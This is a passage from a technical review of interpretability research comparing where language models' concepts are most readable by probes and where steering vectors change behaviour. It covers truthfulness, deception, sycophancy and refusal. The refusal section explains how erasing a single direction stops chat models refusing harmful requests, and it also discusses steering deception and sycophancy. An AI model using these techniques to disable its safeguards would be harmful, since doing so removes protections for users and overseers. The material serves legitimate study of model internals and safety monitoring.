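| Certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |

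The heads ranked by effect left fewer vulnerabilities in every row, most clearly for cross-site scripting, but they also broke more programs in four of the five rows. Yan and Yao multiply the share of correct programs by the share without the vulnerability. On that score, the probe-ranked heads do better for path traversal, code injection and deserialisation, partly because they often changed little. The numbers are rough, because there were only 51 to 70 test questions per vulnerability and Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strength on those same questions.

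Both rankings draw on the top quarter of heads by probe accuracy, so the study cannot show whether that quarter is better than the rest. Wang and Veitch's first experiment suggests that it is, at least with mean differences, since most heads in a random draw have poor probes and steering them did little. Probe accuracy may therefore help exclude heads where the mean difference is mostly noise, but help much less in ranking the rest. An accuracy cutoff excludes few heads when almost all of them pass. For certificate checks, 960 of the 1,024 heads had probes at least 65 per cent accurate, while for path traversal none did.

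Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, estimate each head's effect without switching it off. Their concept is whether the model is about to answer a maths problem correctly. They steer with the same formula as Li and colleagues, and θⱼ is the mean difference between problems the model gets right and problems it gets wrong, measured at the last token of the prompt. They choose heads by the score

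sⱼ = u · (Qⱼσⱼθⱼ), with u = Wᵀ(p₊ − p₋)

Here p₊ is the distribution of first tokens in the model's correct answers, p₋ is the same for incorrect answers, and W is the model's final output matrix. The vector in brackets is what steering head j adds to the stream per unit of strength. The score is high when that vector directly favours tokens that tend to open correct answers. The score doesn't account for what later layers do to the vector, so it can't be used to compare heads at very different depths. Dutta and colleagues therefore consider only a group of late layers and steer the eight highest-scoring heads there.

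The baseline method steered the eight heads in the model with the most accurate probes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, this lowered accuracy from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8 to 30.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B. (The unsteered scores in the main results are slightly higher, at 42.4 and 55.2.) Across three models and three benchmarks, steering the probe-chosen heads reduced accuracy in eight of nine cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where accuracy rose from 66.8 to 73.8 per cent. Steering the heads chosen by output effect improved accuracy in all nine cases.

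These are the worst results for probe-chosen heads in any of the studies, but depth could explain much of the damage. In the comparison of layer groups, the best group was the last layer alone for Llama and the last two for Qwen, whereas the probe-chosen heads could be in any layer. Steering an earlier layer can disrupt more computation because more layers follow it. When Dutta and colleagues steered eight random heads from the same late layers, accuracy on MATH-500 was 41.1 per cent, compared with 40.8 without steering and 45.0 with the heads their method selected. Steering late heads without ranking them therefore made almost no difference. The study does not report steering the late-layer heads with the most accurate probes, which would separate the effect of depth from that of ranking.

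The strength of the intervention could also matter, because the search for the probe-chosen heads covered strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations, and a weaker intervention would presumably have done less harm. The baseline's direction is also uncertain, because the main text describes it as the probe direction and the appendix as the mean difference. Li and colleagues found a clear difference between the two.

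The gains from steering the chosen heads depend on the prompt's instruction to answer without showing working. Correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. A steered model usually starts with "To" and then works through the problem briefly. On GSM8K, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 66.8 to 83.7 per cent, about the same as with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning (83.4). If the first word determines whether the model reasons at all, it makes sense that heads close to the output can control it.

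In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which it combines numbers to reach a target, backs out of dead ends, and always writes out its working. Probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the working. But steering with probe weights, mean differences or trained vectors did not consistently improve the answers. A model this small may have no further ability for steering to bring out.

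Ranking heads by output effect seems to work well when the behaviour depends on particular words. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) look for heads whose outputs they can rebuild from the output-matrix vectors of a few relevant words, such as "terrible" and "great" for sentiment. In Mistral-7B, steering these heads with ordinary mean differences lowered a toxicity score from 0.237 to 0.003, while steering probe-chosen heads lowered it to 0.102. A score for positive sentiment fell from 0.630 to 0.012 with the word-based heads and to 0.444 with the probe-chosen heads. For sycophancy, which has no obvious vocabulary, the probe-chosen heads did slightly better, lowering the score from 66.5 to 58.5, compared with 59.3 for the word-based heads. The word-based heads also made the text less predictable, raising perplexity on the toxicity task from 7.2 to 13.0, compared with 8.1 for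 the probe-chosen heads. Some of the word-based heads' advantage may come from stronger steering.

In the same study, changing the heads chosen by probe accuracy had unreliable effects across the three models. It reduced positive sentiment in all three but increased toxicity in two, by 10 and 38 per cent.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) selects heads by their direct contribution to the output scores, then steers them to change which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Steering a random half of all heads instead was substantially worse in every setting and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering exactly the heads that the method had rejected was worse still, and in some settings worse than no steering. Choosing the wrong heads can therefore do harm, even though Wang and Veitch found that trained edits can succeed at many randomly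 chosen heads.

### Better probes, better heads?

Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* that improving the probes made steering much more effective, which would be unlikely if probe accuracy were a poor guide to where to intervene. In a chat version of Llama 2-7B, the correct answer was the most probable one for 33.5 per cent of TruthfulQA questions without steering, 36.4 per cent with the original method and 50.2 per cent with theirs. The improvement carried over to other benchmarks. On ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy was 41.2 per cent without steering, 40.3 per cent with the original method and 44.3 per cent with theirs.

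They replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer, and averaged the probe's input over the last four tokens of the answer instead of using only the final token. They also averaged over the last six tokens to compute the steering vectors. The first two changes affect which heads the method selects, but the third changes what it adds to them, so the full result does not show how much of the gain comes from the choice of heads.

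Two partial versions of the method help show where the gain comes from. With the new probe but only the final token, accuracy was 40.8 per cent, 4.4 points above the original method. The vector for any given head is the same in both methods, so the gain should come from choosing different heads. But the side effect was also much larger, with a KL of 1.40 compared with 0.40, so some of the gain may reflect stronger steering. With the linear probe and several tokens, accuracy was 43.0 per cent, a gain of 6.6 points, and the KL was only 0.25. A larger disturbance cannot explain this gain, but it could come from the heads or the vectors, since both changed. When Hoscilowicz and colleagues varied the token counts for the probe and the vectors separately, the probe's count had a particularly strong effect, which suggests that the choice of heads contributes.

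Better probes probably find somewhat better heads for truthfulness. Measuring how much better would require steering the old heads, the new heads and random heads with the same kind of vector, the same K and equal side effects. Hoscilowicz and colleagues did not fully make any of these comparisons. Their total gain over the unsteered model is 16.7 points. Yin and colleagues gained 18.2 points on the same measure by training vectors at random heads in the base version of that model.

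## Truthfulness, deception and sycophancy across layers

Li and colleagues trained probes first and then steered where the probes were most accurate. Marks and Tegmark instead began by using activation patching to find the sites that affect a model's answer to a true-or-false question, and then trained their probes at those sites. Their work lets researchers compare the layers that affect the answer with the layers where true and false statements separate.

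### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark read truth from LLaMA-2-13B's activation at the full stop ending the statement, in layer 15 of 40. This was the deepest site at the end of the statement where replacing the activation changed the answer. Replacing the full stop's activation in later layers had little effect on the answer, presumably because the model had already passed the result on to the end of the prompt.

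They plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation to see where true and false statements separate. The statements overlap in the first layers and separate rapidly in the early-middle layers, or somewhat later if a statement joins two claims with "and". The plots then look much the same up to the late-middle layers. Truth is easy to read at the layers that affect the answer, but it also stays readable at deeper layers that hardly affect the answer.

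The feature that separates true statements from false ones can change from layer to layer. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is the opposite of the direction for negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in France"). The two directions are roughly at right angles at layer 12 and line up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers encode how closely the city and the country are associated, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements could therefore score well at an early layer without detecting truth, and steering with its direction might change something other than the model's representation of truth.

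The choice of token matters too. Activations at a statement's last word sometimes cluster by that word, so that all statements ending in "China" group together whether they are true or false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop carries information about the whole statement when the statement is about a city, but not when it is about the meaning of a Spanish word.

Marks and Tegmark steered all the sites at the end of the statement together, so their results don't include a steering curve. Sadeghi and Becker measured one for truthfulness. These are some of their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

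| Layer | 8 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.931 | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Steering effect | 0.309 | 0.455 | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

At layer 28, truth is almost as readable as at layer 10, but steering has only about 2 per cent of the effect. The drop is even more sudden in Gemma, where the steering effect falls from 0.561 to 0.046 between layers 21 and 27, while AUROC only falls from 0.968 to 0.964. For truthfulness, the best layers for reading and steering are close together, but probe accuracy barely falls in layers that are far too deep for steering. The main danger in choosing a layer by probe accuracy is therefore picking one of these deeper layers.

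*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested interventions at the five layers where each probe did best and reported the layer with the median effect. It didn't simply use each probe's best layer, partly because that was sometimes the last one, where the software returned invalid numbers after an intervention.

### Steering the layers with the best probes

von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, asked whether better detection leads to better steering for concepts other than truthfulness. They added humour, creativity, the quality of a reply and its appropriateness, which means helping with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. For each concept, they trained probes on 512 labelled examples in two Llama 2 and two Mistral models, ranked the layers by probe accuracy, and steered the top 8, 16, 24 or 32.

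Strong steering can make a concept more frequent while ruining the text. They therefore divided the effect by the loss of fluency:

normalised effect = [p(α) − p(0)] / [PPL(α) / PPL(0)]

Here p(α) is the share of replies that show the concept at strength α. PPL is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of 128 high-quality conversations. If steering raises the share from 30 to 70 per cent but doubles the perplexity, the normalised effect is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. The researchers tried 31 strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and fitted a curve to the results. Their final score is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points. A score of 1 would mean that steering can take the concept from never present to always present without making the text less fluent.

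More accurate probes clearly steered better for truthfulness, but for the other concepts the relationship was weak or absent. For example, steering with the appropriateness probes' directions mostly made the models more or less willing to comply with any request, toxic or not. In one Mistral model, the direction from logistic regression, the most accurate method, scored 0.17 for its effect on compliance. A direction from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main axis of variation without using labels, scored 1.00, even though PCA detected concepts much less well.

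Even the result for truthfulness may depend heavily on one weak method. The PCA directions scored only 0.04 to 0.10 for truthfulness, while the logistic regression and mean-difference directions scored 0.18 to 0.43.

These comparisons are between probes and concepts, and they provide little evidence about single layers. The models have 32 layers, so the ranking makes no difference when the top 32 are all steered. For each behaviour, the best setting steered 16 or 24 layers, and a selection that large would probably include many of the layers that matter under any ranking.

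### Contrastive activation addition, one layer at a time

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested each layer separately for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with two options and appended either the answer that shows the behaviour or the one that doesn't. Each layer's steering vector was the mean difference in activations between the two cases at the answer letter. They added or subtracted this vector once at every token after the question, and measured the change in the probability of each answer on 50 new questions.

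Steering worked best at similar layers for all seven behaviours, around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat and usually layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B version. In plots of the activations, the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the smaller model, this happened suddenly between layers 9 and 10. By this rough measure, steering worked best about three layers after the two kinds of answer first separated in the smaller model, and one or two layers after in the larger one.

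The agreement is good, but it concerns the layer where the classes first become separable, and a probe's accuracy can peak much later. It fits Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results, in which steering at the earliest layer with near-best AUROC recovered at least 94 per cent of the steering effect.

The sweep used the same multiplier at every layer and left the vectors at their natural lengths, which vary by layer. Panickssery and colleagues warn that this could have shifted the best layer. The peak for sycophancy is also less informative than the others, because multiple-choice steering hardly worked for it. At layer 13 of the larger model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting it. For hallucination, the corresponding figures were 0.54, 0.78 and 0.42.

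In a second experiment, they added the vector from layer 13 at other layers. The effect was larger at some earlier layers than at layer 13, and it dropped steeply around layer 17. The best layer for computing a vector may therefore be deeper than the best layer for adding it. The residual stream's vectors grow with depth, which could explain part of the advantage of earlier layers but doesn't easily explain the sudden drop near layer 17.

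### Three behaviours in one model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Nimun Bajwa and Massimo Poesio (2026), reports much larger gaps for two of its three behaviours. It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA sweep, and applies the same procedure to deception, high stakes and sycophancy.

For deception, the researchers put each of 306 true facts in the assistant's reply and cut it off before its last five words. The system prompt described the assistant as either honest or deceptive, and the probe could read only the unfinished fact. Those words are the same in both versions, so the probe has to detect how the system prompt changed the model's processing of them. For high stakes, the probe reads a user's message and has to detect whether the situation could have serious consequences, such as a dam about to fail.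 For sycophancy, the assistant replies to a professor who has stated a belief. The reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim, and as candid if the reply is true. In 29 per cent of the candid examples, the professor is right and the assistant agrees.

Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for detection with a mean difference probe, averaging over the tokens it could read. For steering, they took the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect when steered one at a time:

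| Behaviour | Probe-best layer | AUROC there | Best steering window | Position of the probe-best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 | Inside the window |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 | 10 layers after its end |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 | 9 layers after its end |

Their measure of steering is the normalised indirect effect (NIE), the same scale on which Marks and Tegmark scored truth directions. The model reads a transcript without the behaviour and then a question such as "Was the assistant in the dialogue above being deceptive?" Two worked examples come first, so that the model answers YES or NO. Let PD be the probability of YES minus the probability of NO. Then

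NIE = [PD(steered) − PD(off)] / [PD(on) − PD(off)]

PD(off) is the average PD for transcripts without the behaviour, PD(on) is the average for transcripts with it, and PD(steered) is the average for transcripts without it while the model is being steered. If the three values are −0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, steering has raised PD by 0.4, which is half the gap between PD(off) and PD(on), so the NIE is 0.5. At an NIE of 1, the steered transcripts have the same average PD as real examples of the behaviour, and at higher values steering has pushed PD past that average.

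Steering strength is also scaled to the data at each layer, so a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average activation with it.

### How firm are the reading peaks?

For deception, AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000. Choosing the earliest of the best-scoring layers put the probe-best layer inside the steering window, but five of the ten near-perfect layers lie beyond that window. With slightly different data, the same procedure could have produced a gap of several layers between probing and steering.

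The window agrees fairly well with other work. Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness best at layers 10 and 12 of the same model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) finds that an intention to lie becomes easier to distinguish from truthful answering around layers 4 to 10, and steers at layers 10 to 14.

Perfect detection at layer 12 also depends on the kind of deception. The probe still reached 0.992 on a set where, as in training, the answers are identical and only the system prompt makes them honest or deceptive. Its score fell to 0.654 on Roleplaying, where characters with a reason to lie give different honest and dishonest answers. Layer 12 may be good for detecting that the context calls for deception, and another layer might be better for detecting lies from their content.

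For the concept of high stakes, the gap depends partly on how one measures the reading peak. Bajwa and Poesio note that McKenzie and colleagues, whose training data they reused, had chosen layer 31 of 80 in a larger Llama model, using the accuracy of logistic regression instead of the AUROC of a mean difference. That layer is 39 per cent of the way through, equivalent to about layer 12 in the smaller model, just two layers after the steering window. Either the different model or the different probe could explain the change.

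The late reading peak for sycophancy is easier to explain, because to recognise sycophancy a model has to combine the fact that the reply agrees with the fact that the claim is false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), the source of the data Bajwa and Poesio used, examined where models distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. In the 48-layer model Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. Probes separated the two kinds of agreement only moderately in layers 5 to 15, but almost perfectly in layers 20 to 30. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern.

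Steering at layers 6 to 10 may therefore act mainly on agreement. Suppose a layer encodes only whether the assistant agrees. All sycophantic replies agree, while 71 per cent of the candid ones correct the professor, so the mean difference at that layer would point from correcting to agreeing. A probe using this difference would still score an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.855, because it would separate sycophantic replies from corrections and have to guess only between sycophantic and genuine agreement. Bajwa and Poesio list as a limitation that they did not test their probes on that distinction.

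Vennemeyer and colleagues found no such early window when they measured the model's answers. In Qwen3-30B, steering first had an effect around layer 20 (about layer 13 when scaled to 32 layers), where sycophantic and genuine agreement had separated. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering sycophantic agreement at a fixed strength worked selectively at 41 per cent of the layers. At those layers, it changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as it changed genuine agreement or praise.

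Probes could detect exaggerated praise of the user by layer 8 of Qwen3-30B. If steering this praise also started to work only around layer 20, probes could detect it about 12 layers before steering could change it.

### Judging a transcript and writing a reply

The NIE might be higher at early layers because Bajwa and Poesio steer only the transcript, while the model answers after the question that follows. An edit at layer 20 comes too late if attention heads have already copied most of the relevant information from the transcript by layer 15. When the model writes its own reply, steering can also change each new token directly, so deeper layers might work better.

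The best window is also chosen by adding up the effects of steering single layers, and steering those layers together can produce a different result. Five pushes of one unit can build up to nearly five units in the residual stream. For sycophancy, the chosen window had the largest total NIE at a coefficient of 1. But when Bajwa and Poesio steered all five layers together at that coefficient, the model became less likely to call the transcripts sycophantic. The NIE was −0.53 on new examples of the same kind and −0.92 on arithmetic questions.

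To test whether steering changed behaviour, they also removed the assistant's last reply and had the steered model write a new one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24 replies per setting from 1 to 10, separately for the behaviour and for coherence. The results below are for the mean difference. AI Liar is the set with identical honest and deceptive answers, and Anthropic-HH consists of real conversations with an assistant.

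| Test set | NIE at +1 / +2 | Behaviour at 0 / +1 / +2 | Coherence at 0 / +1 / +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.00 / 0.05 | 2.1 / 2.0 / 2.9 | 5.1 / 8.7 / 7.0 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.13 / 0.35 | 6.7 / 7.1 / 6.7 | 6.3 / 6.8 / 4.1 |
| High stakes, same kind as training | 1.54 / 1.57 | 4.1 / 5.9 / 7.5 | 4.2 / 5.2 / 3.4 |
| High stakes, Anthropic-HH | 0.72 / 1.34 | 1.7 / 1.9 / 2.4 | 6.2 / 5.8 / 3.9 |
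| Sycophancy, same kind as training | −0.53 / 0.68 | 1.1 / 9.7 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.9 / 1.0 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92 / 0.40 | 1.0 / 9.4 / 1.0 | 8.2 / 4.2 / 1.0 |

The two measures clearly agree only for high-stakes messages of the same kind as the training data. On Anthropic-HH, an NIE of 1.34 means the model rated harmless conversations as more serious than it normally rates the serious ones, yet its replies hardly became more urgent. On Roleplaying, the NIE rose to 0.35 while the deception score ended where it started.

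For sycophancy, the replies at a coefficient of 1 almost always adopted the user's false belief, even though the NIE was negative. These replies were also barely coherent. At 0.5 the model stayed candid and fluent, and at 2 the text broke down completely, so any useful strength must lie between these two values, a narrow range that the study sampled only once. Layers 6 to 10 can evidently influence sycophancy, but the strength needed could not have been identified from the NIE.

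A high NIE can also reflect a small denominator, which here is the unsteered gap in PD between high-stakes and low-stakes messages. On the high-stakes messages, the NIE ranged from −4.30 at a coefficient of −2 to 1.57 at +2, a difference of 5.87. PD lies between −1 and 1, so it can change by at most 2, and the unsteered gap can be at most 2 / 5.87, or 0.34. The model's yes-or-no answers therefore distinguished the two kinds of message only modestly, even though a mean difference probe at layer 20 separated them with an AUROC of 0.962.

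Bajwa and Poesio's results show that, for two behaviours, a model's judgement of a transcript is easiest to shift at layers 6 to 10, well before the layers where probes read those behaviours best. They steered the model's own replies only at the windows that the NIE had selected, so they did not test whether steering those replies would work better at layer 19 or 20. For sycophancy, the answers that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured suggest that somewhat deeper layers could work.

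## Refusal: recognising a harmful request and declining it

To refuse a harmful request, a chat model has to represent the request as harmful and then decide to decline it. In most test data, harm and refusal go together, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones. A probe that separates these prompts may therefore be detecting the harm, the decision or both, whereas steering changes whether the model refuses only if it affects the decision. If probing and steering work best at different sites, they may be targeting different concepts. The same problem came up with sycophancy, where a probe at a late layer may detect agreement with a false claim while steering at an early layer changes agreement of any kind.

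### A direction chosen by its effect

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controls refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and erasing it prevents the model from refusing harmful ones. Their forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes this as a possible bottleneck, a single feature through which all refusals pass. If that is right, many parts of the model could contain evidence that a request is harmful, but only edits that reach the bottleneck would change the response.

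The candidate directions were differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, taken at each layer and at several tokens of the chat template. This template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. An 80-layer model with five such tokens has 400 candidates. Arditi and colleagues kept the directions that induced refusal when added and had little side effect on harmless prompts. From these, they chose the one with the largest causal effect on refusal, rather than ranking directions by how well they classify prompts.

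The chosen layers were between 26 and 78 per cent of the way through the models, with a median of 56 per cent. The selection excluded the last fifth of the layers in advance, so the range does not show that those layers would have worked worse.

The directions come from these layers, which are not necessarily the best layers to edit. Erasing a direction changes every layer, so it can't show whether a particular layer is a good place to steer. Only the requirement that a direction induce refusal tests this, because the researchers add the direction only at the layer it came from.

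*Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs* tested this for Llama-2-7b-chat by adding the vectors at different layers while the model processed harmless instructions. Refusals rose sharply after about layer 10 of 32, close to where Panickssery and colleagues saw refusing and non-refusing answers separate in the same model. So refusal in this model becomes readable and steerable at almost the same depth, although the two studies used different prompts.

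Some studies do not search for the best layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts refusal directions at 36, 62.5 and 75 per cent of the depth and injects refusal at the earliest. That depth is within the range Arditi and colleagues found, but well before its median.

### Choosing the layer without generating text

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) choose a refusal direction by examining the model's activations instead of its replies. They first find the 10% of layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. In ordinary chat models, these layers tend to be in the second half. The researchers then add a candidate direction while the model processes harmless prompts, and measure how closely the activations at those layers resemble the activations for harmful prompts. The score also includes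 the reverse test, in which they remove the direction while the model processes harmful prompts and compare the activations with those for harmless prompts. The method measures the effect at one set of layers and considers other layers for the edit.

The method takes some account of the model's output, since it discards directions that change the next-token predictions on harmless prompts too much (a KL divergence above 0.1). But it doesn't need generated text or a list of phrases that count as a refusal.

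In the seven models where both methods found a direction, COSMIC chose either the same layer as Arditi and colleagues' method or an adjacent one. These layers were between about a third and five eighths of the way through the model. The methods chose different token positions in three of the seven models. Activations alone are evidently enough to find a good layer for refusal, provided the test measures how an edit changes later layers and not just how well a layer separates the prompts.

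Siu and colleagues note that many of the chosen layers lie where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts are nearly parallel. This is weak evidence of a gap between reading and steering, because cosine similarity is a poor measure of how easily a probe can tell the prompts apart. If the two averages are vectors of length 10 that differ by a vector of length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.995. Yet if individual prompts vary by only 0.1 along the line between the averages, a probe would separate them perfectly.

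The best layer also depended on the kind of edit. Siu and colleagues tried a second intervention, which edits only one layer and sets the refusal component to its average level on harmless prompts instead of to zero. For this intervention, COSMIC selected a layer that was one to eight layers deeper in each of the seven models. The difference was largest in an eighth model, Gemma-2-27B, where Arditi and colleagues' method found no suitable direction. COSMIC selected layer 0 for the original intervention, and adding that direction hardly ever made the model refuse harmless prompts. It selected layer 21 for the second intervention, and the model then refused 76 per cent of harmless prompts.

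### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, at the end of the template, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. The model has read the full instruction at both positions, so a difference between them reflects further processing rather than new information about the request.

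To find out what each position encodes, they used the prompts on which harm and refusal come apart. They first located two clusters of activations at each layer, one for harmful instructions the model refused and one for harmless instructions it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to:

| Position | Harmful but accepted | Harmless but refused | What the position seems to encode |
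|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless | Harmfulness |
| Last token of the prompt | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful | Refusal |

Averaged over the middle layers, the last token of the instruction was the only one of the nearby positions tested that sorted both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model. Researchers usually read refusal at the end of the prompt. Searching every layer there would still miss the best position for reading harmfulness.

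The second row has another possible explanation. A model might accept a harmful instruction because it misjudged it as harmless. The instruction's activation would then lie near the accepted cluster even if the position encoded only harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried steering, using a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions.

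One experiment separated the two effects by asking the model whether a user's request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a harmful request, the unsteered model answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No".

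Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction triggers words of refusal directly. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Adding the harmfulness direction normally produces refusals, but here it produces "Certainly", which a general push towards refusing words could not explain. The unchanged "No" for the cake is weaker evidence for the second claim, because the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" even for a harmful request. We would therefore expect "No" whether or not the direction had also changed the model's judgement.

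A reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, so the refusal direction might not control refusal in the usual sense. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's effect, which is to elicit words that express refusal in the context. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they would expect a mix of declined requests and answers like "No".

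*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that orthogonal directions can still affect each other under intervention, so low cosine similarity does not establish that harmfulness and refusal are independent. The two appear to interact in this way. If their directions are almost perpendicular but adding the harmfulness direction still causes refusals, later layers probably convert the judgement of harm into a decision to refuse.

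The order of these steps affects where an edit can work. As in the Chicago example, changing harmfulness at the instruction would have little effect once attention heads have copied it to the template, but changing refusal at the end of the prompt could still work. The best layer for an edit may therefore be earlier at the instruction than at the template, though Zhao and colleagues compared directions and did not test this at each layer.

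The token position selected within the template also differs between models. For the Llama 3.1 models, Arditi and colleagues' method selected the fifth token from the end, which in that template is the marker directly after the user's instruction. For Qwen2.5-7B, it selected the last token. Comparing layers at the last token in both models therefore means using the preferred position for Qwen but a less suitable one for Llama.

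The end of the instruction is a useful place to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters and tested it on prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply with harmful requests. It classified 75 per cent correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness reading also barely changed after further training made models accept harmful instructions. A monitor can therefore work well at a site that no longer determines what the model does.

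### When one label covers two concepts

On ordinary test data, the harmfulness label and the refusal label almost always match. Suppose a set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the model refuses 490 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only harm, but does so perfectly, would predict refusal correctly for 980 prompts, or 98 per cent. If the set instead had 250 prompts for each combination of harmful or harmless and refused or accepted, the same probe would be right only half the time.

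Arditi and colleagues compute their directions from harmful and harmless prompts, and acknowledge that what they call the refusal direction may represent something like harm or danger. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) groups prompts by whether the model refused them. These labels match the model's behaviour, but they separate refusal from harmfulness only if the data contain enough harmful prompts that the model answered or harmless prompts that it refused.

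Siu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although their aim was to test COSMIC on a model that refuses everything. A system prompt told the model to decline every request. They then computed the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts as usual. Since the model declines both, its visible behaviour no longer differs between the groups, and the direction should mostly reflect harm. Without the system prompt, they added each direction on harmless prompts and recorded how often the model refused:

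| Model | Direction from ordinary prompts | Direction from prompts the model always declines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 1% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction computed without a difference in behaviour works almost as well, which fits the finding that a harmfulness direction can cause refusals. In Qwen2.5-72B, it stops working, with a drop from 63 to 1 per cent. The choice of layer and token can't explain this drop, because both of that model's directions came from layer 58 and the same token. Someone who tested only the second direction might have concluded that layer 58 was a bad place to steer.

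The drop may have other explanations. A model that has to decline everything may process the harmfulness of a request less thoroughly, which would weaken the direction. Siu and colleagues think the activations still contain a hidden distinction between requests the model would normally refuse and those it would not. Even so, the comparison shows how much the choice of training prompts can change the apparent quality of a site.

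The meaning of "refusal" can also change with depth. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates refusal in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 42 layers, into a component for content safety and one for deflecting questions about the model itself. Removing the content-safety component at layer 9 hardly changed the response to harmful prompts (0.05 points on the study's compliance scale). The effect was clear at layer 20 and was still 0.75 at layer 31, although the interval there runs from 0.15 to 1.50. The same removal at layer 31 also changed responses to questions about the model by 0.65. The study suggests that this late layer encodes the wording of refusals more than the type of request.

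A probe on an early layer could also separate harmful from harmless prompts fairly well by vocabulary alone, because words such as "malware" are much more common in harmful prompts. That might be why layers 0 to 2 of Llama-3.2-1B separate the prompts with 65 to 88 per cent accuracy in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), even though steering at those layers does not reduce refusal.

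Labelling error is a good explanation for some of the gap between reading harmfulness and steering refusal. If it is correct, the gap should shrink when the probe and the intervention target the same concept. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) offers some support, since directions from its harmfulness probes also steer well. But *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* finds that the subspaces for harm and refusal in Qwen3-1.7B contain partly shared and partly separate information across layers, so relabelling the data may not isolate one concept from the other.

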